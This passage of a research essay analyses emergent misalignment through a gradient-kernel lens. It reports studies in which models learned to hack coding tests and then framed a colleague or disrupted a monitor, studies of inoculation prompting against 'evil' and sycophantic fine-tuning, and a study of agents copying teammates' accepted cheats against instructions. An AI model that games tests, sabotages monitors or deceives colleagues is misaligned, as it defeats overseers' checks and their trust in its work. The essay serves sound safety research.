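where p is the success rate and v is the average gradient of the rewarded answers at the start.

A company could estimate v before training by sampling answers and scoring them. It could then take the inner product of v with the gradient of a malicious answer to forecast whether training will make that answer more likely. Wang and colleagues didn't test this method, which is an inference from the theorem. It would probably fail for cheats that the model discovers late in training. If one rewarded answer in 10,000 is a cheat at the start, cheating contributes only a ten-thousandth of the weight in v, even if nearly all rewarded answers are cheats by the end.

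Extrapolating from part of a run is more practical. Weights extrapolated from steps 0 and 300 gave the best math scores when extended to around step 900, beyond which errors in the slope lowered the scores. The same method could track the log-odds of malicious answers, which may rise long before such answers are common enough to count.

### Cheating that spreads

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, for example by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to do this in the company's own coding environments also behaved in misaligned ways on unrelated evaluations. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe the experiment's design and repeat it with open models at the UK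 AI Security Institute.

The models learned about the hacks either from a prompt that described them and asked the model not to use them, or from earlier fine-tuning on about 70,000 invented documents, such as blog posts and news articles, that described them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded programs that passed the tests, in an environment with three exploitable flaws. A control model had the same training with the flaws fixed.

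The table shows the runs that learned to hack from the documents alone.

| Run | Overall misalignment score | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Misalignment did spread, but not reliably, and most of the increase came from one test, on framing a colleague. Olmo 32B clearly became more misaligned than its control, while the evidence for Olmo 7B is weaker because its control also drifted toward misalignment. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models didn't learn to hack from the documents. Both did when the researchers combined the documents with hints, but the larger one became less misaligned. The documents alone also made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, an effect MacDiarmid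 and colleagues had not found.

A kernel account allows for such differences, because how rewarding a hack affects other behavior depends on gradients that vary between models. On this account, what the model writes before it hacks could also matter. The reward reinforces every token of a successful answer, including any written plan to cheat, and the gradient of such a plan may overlap more with the gradient of a malicious answer than the code's gradient does. Golechha and colleagues found that with a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, Olmo 32B more often hacked without mentioning it in its reasoning. They suspect this is why it became less misaligned, but they didn't measure gradients, so the kernel explanation is untested.

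### Asking for the bad behavior

Inoculation prompting is a way to limit such spread. The developer leaves the training answers unchanged but adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then removes it after training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish," the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to insecure-code data greatly reduced emergent misalignment, while the model still learned to write insecure code. In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used the method against reward hacking in supervised fine-tuning by asking for code that works only on the given test cases.

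The residual suggests an explanation, as it did for the model trained on insecure code that users had requested. If the instruction already makes the bad answer likely, training has little left to change. Suppose a bad answer has a probability of 1% without the instruction and 90% with it, and training in either setting raises it to 98% there. Training must raise the log-odds by 8.5 without the instruction but by only 1.7 with it. If 80% of the rise carries over to ordinary prompts, normal training raises the rate of bad answers there from 1% to 90%, while inoculated training raises it only to 4%, even though the answers and the kernel are the same.

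This calculation is an inference, though Tan and colleagues proposed the same idea informally. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a formal version in which the instruction "explains away" the trait. The reward left to learn is the original reward minus a multiple of how much the instruction raises the answer's log-probability.

Several results support this reading. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that elicit the behavior more strongly before training protect better, so a developer can compare instructions in advance. Tan and colleagues found that a placebo instruction with similar wording that didn't mention the flaws in the code didn't work. After they taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, the instruction "You are Bob" protected against learning Spanish. The same test with a character who wrote in capitals gave weaker protection.

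Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested the explanation more directly by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on "evil" answers. Before training, instructions that asked for evil made these answers less surprising, lowering their average loss from 3.70 to 3.36, while neutral instructions raised it to 3.83. But the loss fell by only 9%, whereas the evil score after training fell from 91.7 to 31.6 out of 100. For the residual to explain this, the loss would have to drop mainly on the tokens that carry the trait. The researchers leave that question to future work.

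They also found that the instructions reduced the gradient's component along the model's "evil" direction to nearly zero. But removing that component hardly changed the result, with or without an instruction. The protection therefore can't depend on that one direction, though the residual could still shrink in other directions.

#### Rival explanations

Alternatively, the model may learn the trait but tie it to the instruction. In kernel terms, the instruction is a feature that every training prompt has and ordinary prompts lack, so part of the learned change depends on it. Suppose the features that training and ordinary prompts share have a squared strength of 1, and the instruction has a squared strength of 3. The minimum-norm solution then carries 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, of the trait over to ordinary prompts. If the training examples are divided equally among three unrelated instructions, the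 figure rises to 50%, because the shared features help fit every example while each instruction helps fit only a third of them.

Grant and colleagues found a difference in this direction. When they trained on sycophantic answers, the score was 94.1 without protection, 41.1 with instructions drawn from a set of three, and 5.6 on average with a single fixed instruction. The residual alone doesn't explain why three similar instructions would protect so much less than one. A link to an arbitrary cue can't be the whole explanation either, because random sentences and neutral instructions left at least 95% of the evil behavior in place.

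There is also evidence that the trait remains in the model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that inoculated models can still show broad misalignment when given the right cue, even "You write secure code". In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) found misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% with the original malicious instruction. To predict which other prompts would bring the behavior back, they compared the model's internal states under each prompt with its average state on the training examples. These predictions had rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.77 for two sizes of Qwen, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for a measure of text similarity.

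This similarity measure resembles a kernel, but Kwon and colleagues computed it after fine-tuning and chose the layer where it worked best. A forecast would have to use the original model and a layer chosen in advance.

The persona account can also explain the protection, since answers given on request are weak evidence of an assistant's character. It is hard to separate from the residual account, because an instruction that gives the assistant a reason for the behavior also makes the behavior more likely. Tan and colleagues found that training on unpopular tastes in art and music caused some misalignment, and that the malicious instruction reduced it. This result might help separate the two accounts. If the instruction doesn't make those harmless answers more likely, the reduction is hard to reconcile with the residual account. A researcher could check this by measuring the answers' log-probabilities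 with and without the instruction.

#### Inoculation under reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an instruction that asks for cheating can speed up training at first. If it raises the cheating rate p from 0.1% to 50%, the factor p(1 − p) becomes 250 times larger, because the model produces many more cheats to learn from. But the log-odds of cheating then have to rise by only 3.9, instead of 10.8, to reach a rate of 98%. The instruction could therefore make the model learn to cheat sooner while changing its ordinary behavior less.

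The results from open models don't settle whether it does. In the runs by Golechha and colleagues, average misalignment was highest when the prompt asked the model to hack. A reader noted that this seems to conflict with Anthropic's results, and one of the researchers replied that the low rates and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much.

### Behavior that changes without training

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied cheating in models whose weights never changed. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. They could report the fault or, against their instructions, write code that exploited it. Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected.

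When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single sentence in the instructions could also matter. Single agents told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. The effect of seeing an accepted cheat depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 saw one in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

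A theory of weight updates can't predict this change, because only the input changed. All its formulas describe how an output changes when the weights move from θ₀ to θ, and here θ = θ₀, so the predicted change is zero. The kernel doesn't give the answers the model already produces. A kernel forecast of an assistant's honesty would therefore apply only to the contexts the researcher had included.

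Solvable models of in-context learning could in principle fill this gap. In simple versions, the prediction for a new input x is a sum over the examples in the prompt,

y₁(x₁·Mx) + … + yₙ(xₙ·Mx)

where the y's are the examples' labels and M is a matrix that pretraining has fixed. This has the same form as a kernel prediction, with the prompt supplying the data. If we code an accepted cheat as +1 and a rejected one as −1, the model predicts that accepted cheats encourage cheating, which is correct.

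It also makes two other wrong predictions. The first is that each additional accepted cheat has about the same effect, but the first one mattered most. In GPT-4.1, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86%, and two more raised it only to 94%. In log-odds, the first cheat had over four times the effect of the next two together. The ratio was about the same in GPT-5.6 Terra, where the rates were 17%, 58% and 68% with zero, one and three accepted cheats. The second is that a rejected cheat discourages cheating, but most agents copied a cheat that the record labeled rejected. As Vaid suggests, agents may get a working method from the record as well as permission.

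A model in which the agent infers whether cheating is allowed could explain why the effect levels off, since one clear example may be enough for the agent to decide. The model would also need a term for learning the method to explain why the agent copies rejected cheats. Someone could fit such a model to Vaid's data, but a forecast would require parameters obtained from the network or from other experiments.

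The change mostly disappeared when the context was removed. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on 70% of new problems later in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

The behavior could last longer if developers trained later models on the accepted work. The residual account makes the testable prediction that the same cheats would at first push the model toward cheating about 23 times as hard if the developers removed the record from the prompt before training. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 96% of the time, so fine-tuning on its cheats with the record still in the prompt would start with a residual of about 0.04. With only the problem and the code in the prompt, the residual would start at about 0.93.
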